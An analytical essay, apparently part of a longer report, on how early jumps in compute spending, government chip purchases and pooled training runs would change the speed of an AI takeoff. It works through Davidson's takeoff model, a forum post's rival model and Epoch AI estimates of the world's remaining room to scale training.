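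These figures leave out the faster research that extra compute allows before full automation, so they understate the effect of earlier jumps. They also assume that researchers put each new AI to work immediately. A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that runaway growth is only possible if the delay between a technical advance and its use shrinks towards zero. Delays would reduce AI's help with research and make the time taken by each order of magnitude more similar, which would narrow the difference between early and late jumps.

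Effective compute has recently been growing about 15x a year, three and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale as in the example, which would shorten all the times before full automation. At that rate, takeoff would last about 16 months. The tenfold jump would save ten months if it came years before takeoff, seven if it came at the 20% level and three if it came at the 60% level.

In a takeoff that short, a government that waited for AI to reach the 20% level before ordering a large data centre would probably get it after full automation. If AI reaches that level around the end of 2027, as in the earlier projection, data centres ordered in late 2026 would start operating at about the beginning of takeoff or during it.

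### Can early spending make the last stage faster?

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, concludes that spending more on training early makes takeoff faster. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but the post defines takeoff speed differently, as the peak rate of progress after AI can do more than about 90% of cognitive work. Davidson's measure barely covers that stage.

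In the post's model, the explosive stage begins when effective compute reaches a fixed threshold. If more of that compute comes from investment, AI crosses the threshold with less advanced algorithms. That leaves more algorithmic improvements to find, and AI researchers can find them quickly.

The computers used for larger training runs can also run more copies of the finished AI. The post assumes that a hundred times the investment allows ten times as many copies to run. Tripling the pace of early investment raised the peak speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. The model's constants are partly arbitrary, and the post's author warns that the post may be wrong in important ways.

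The research equation gives a smaller effect in the same direction. After a tenfold jump in chips, a project can reach full automation with the same effective compute as on the old path but 2.5 times as many chips. Its algorithms need to be only about 40% as efficient, so it has used up fewer of the easy ideas by then. With λ at 0.5 and r at 1.25, algorithms then improve about 1.4 times as fast, and a 12-month crossing takes about eight months. If the jump came years earlier, researchers would have had time to use the extra compute to improve the algorithms, and much of this effect would disappear. The table therefore gives a range for the earlier jumps.

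According to the post, early spending also does not change peak speed if investment would have reached its maximum before the explosive stage anyway. Nor does the project that concentrates existing chips early reach a higher peak speed, because by full automation it uses the same share of the world's chips as a project that waited, and neither has better algorithms.

According to a reply to the post, the post's model underestimates the benefits of spending early because it treats the room for more spending as fixed, when that room grows as chip factories produce more. If nobody concentrates the new chips, a later buyer can make a bigger leap. Raising training budgets sooner leaves less time for that room to grow.

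The effect of a government's chip purchases on the speed of takeoff depends on how it uses the chips. If it buys ten times as many chips and spreads them among ordinary cloud customers, it adds an order of magnitude of room for the largest run to grow, and takeoff could later be faster. If it puts them straight into the largest run, it adds no such room.

### Could early spending wake everybody else up?

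Davidson gives a reason not to scale up training runs early. Doing so could cause wake-up and bring full automation forward by many years, leaving less time for safety research and other preparations.

His own growth rates don't support an effect that large. Moving wake-up a year earlier brings full automation forward by only about five months, so wake-up would have to come something like a decade earlier to produce it. The risk now comes mainly from other governments, because companies have in effect already woken up. A state that announced a very large programme would show its rivals how much it thought AI was worth, and they could respond with programmes of their own. None of the models includes this.

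In the Full Takeoff Model, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Its date depends on how much compute the easiest tasks need, and a formula in the model's code sets those requirements.

Suppose new evidence suggests that full automation needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10^32. Although nothing about the easy tasks has changed, the code stretches the whole curve, so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 FLOP, roughly a twelfth. With Davidson's other best guesses unchanged, wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. If the code instead fixed the requirements for the easy tasks as fractions of the 20% level, wake-up would not move.

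The model is a poor guide to whether a particular jump would trigger wake-up. A tenfold jump increases the largest run by a factor of ten, and the choice of curve shape moves the threshold by just as much.

### How much room is left?

Davidson expected the room to scale up the largest run to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because spending on that run would grow much faster than the supply of chips. A similar calculation for the end of 2025 gives about two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation then. At about 10^15 operations a second each, they could perform 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Ten per cent of that is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run.

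This is an original estimate and only roughly comparable with Davidson's, which also counted graphics processors in ordinary computers. If a developer has secretly done a larger run, there is less room.

The remaining room would also be hard for one company to use. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would take all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 for about a year, even at their full theoretical speed, so OpenAI would have to stop its experiments and turn away its customers. The five leading developers together could do it in about four months, on Berg and Ho's assumptions about chip speed. Most of the remaining room is therefore available only to a project that pools several companies' chips, and such a project would also give up the experiments that improve algorithms.

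Even without a jump in state spending, leading AI companies are using up their room to grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 4x a year while the world's stock triples each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. To keep growing 4x a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

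If the largest runs keep growing 5x a year and the stock of chips 3x, there will still be about one and a half orders of magnitude of room to scale up by pooling chips at the end of 2027, enough for a pooled project to cross a small gap very quickly. By the early 2030s companies may have used most of that room, which would make takeoff slower for a given gap. A government that wanted a large jump at that point would have to pay for new chips and order them several years ahead.
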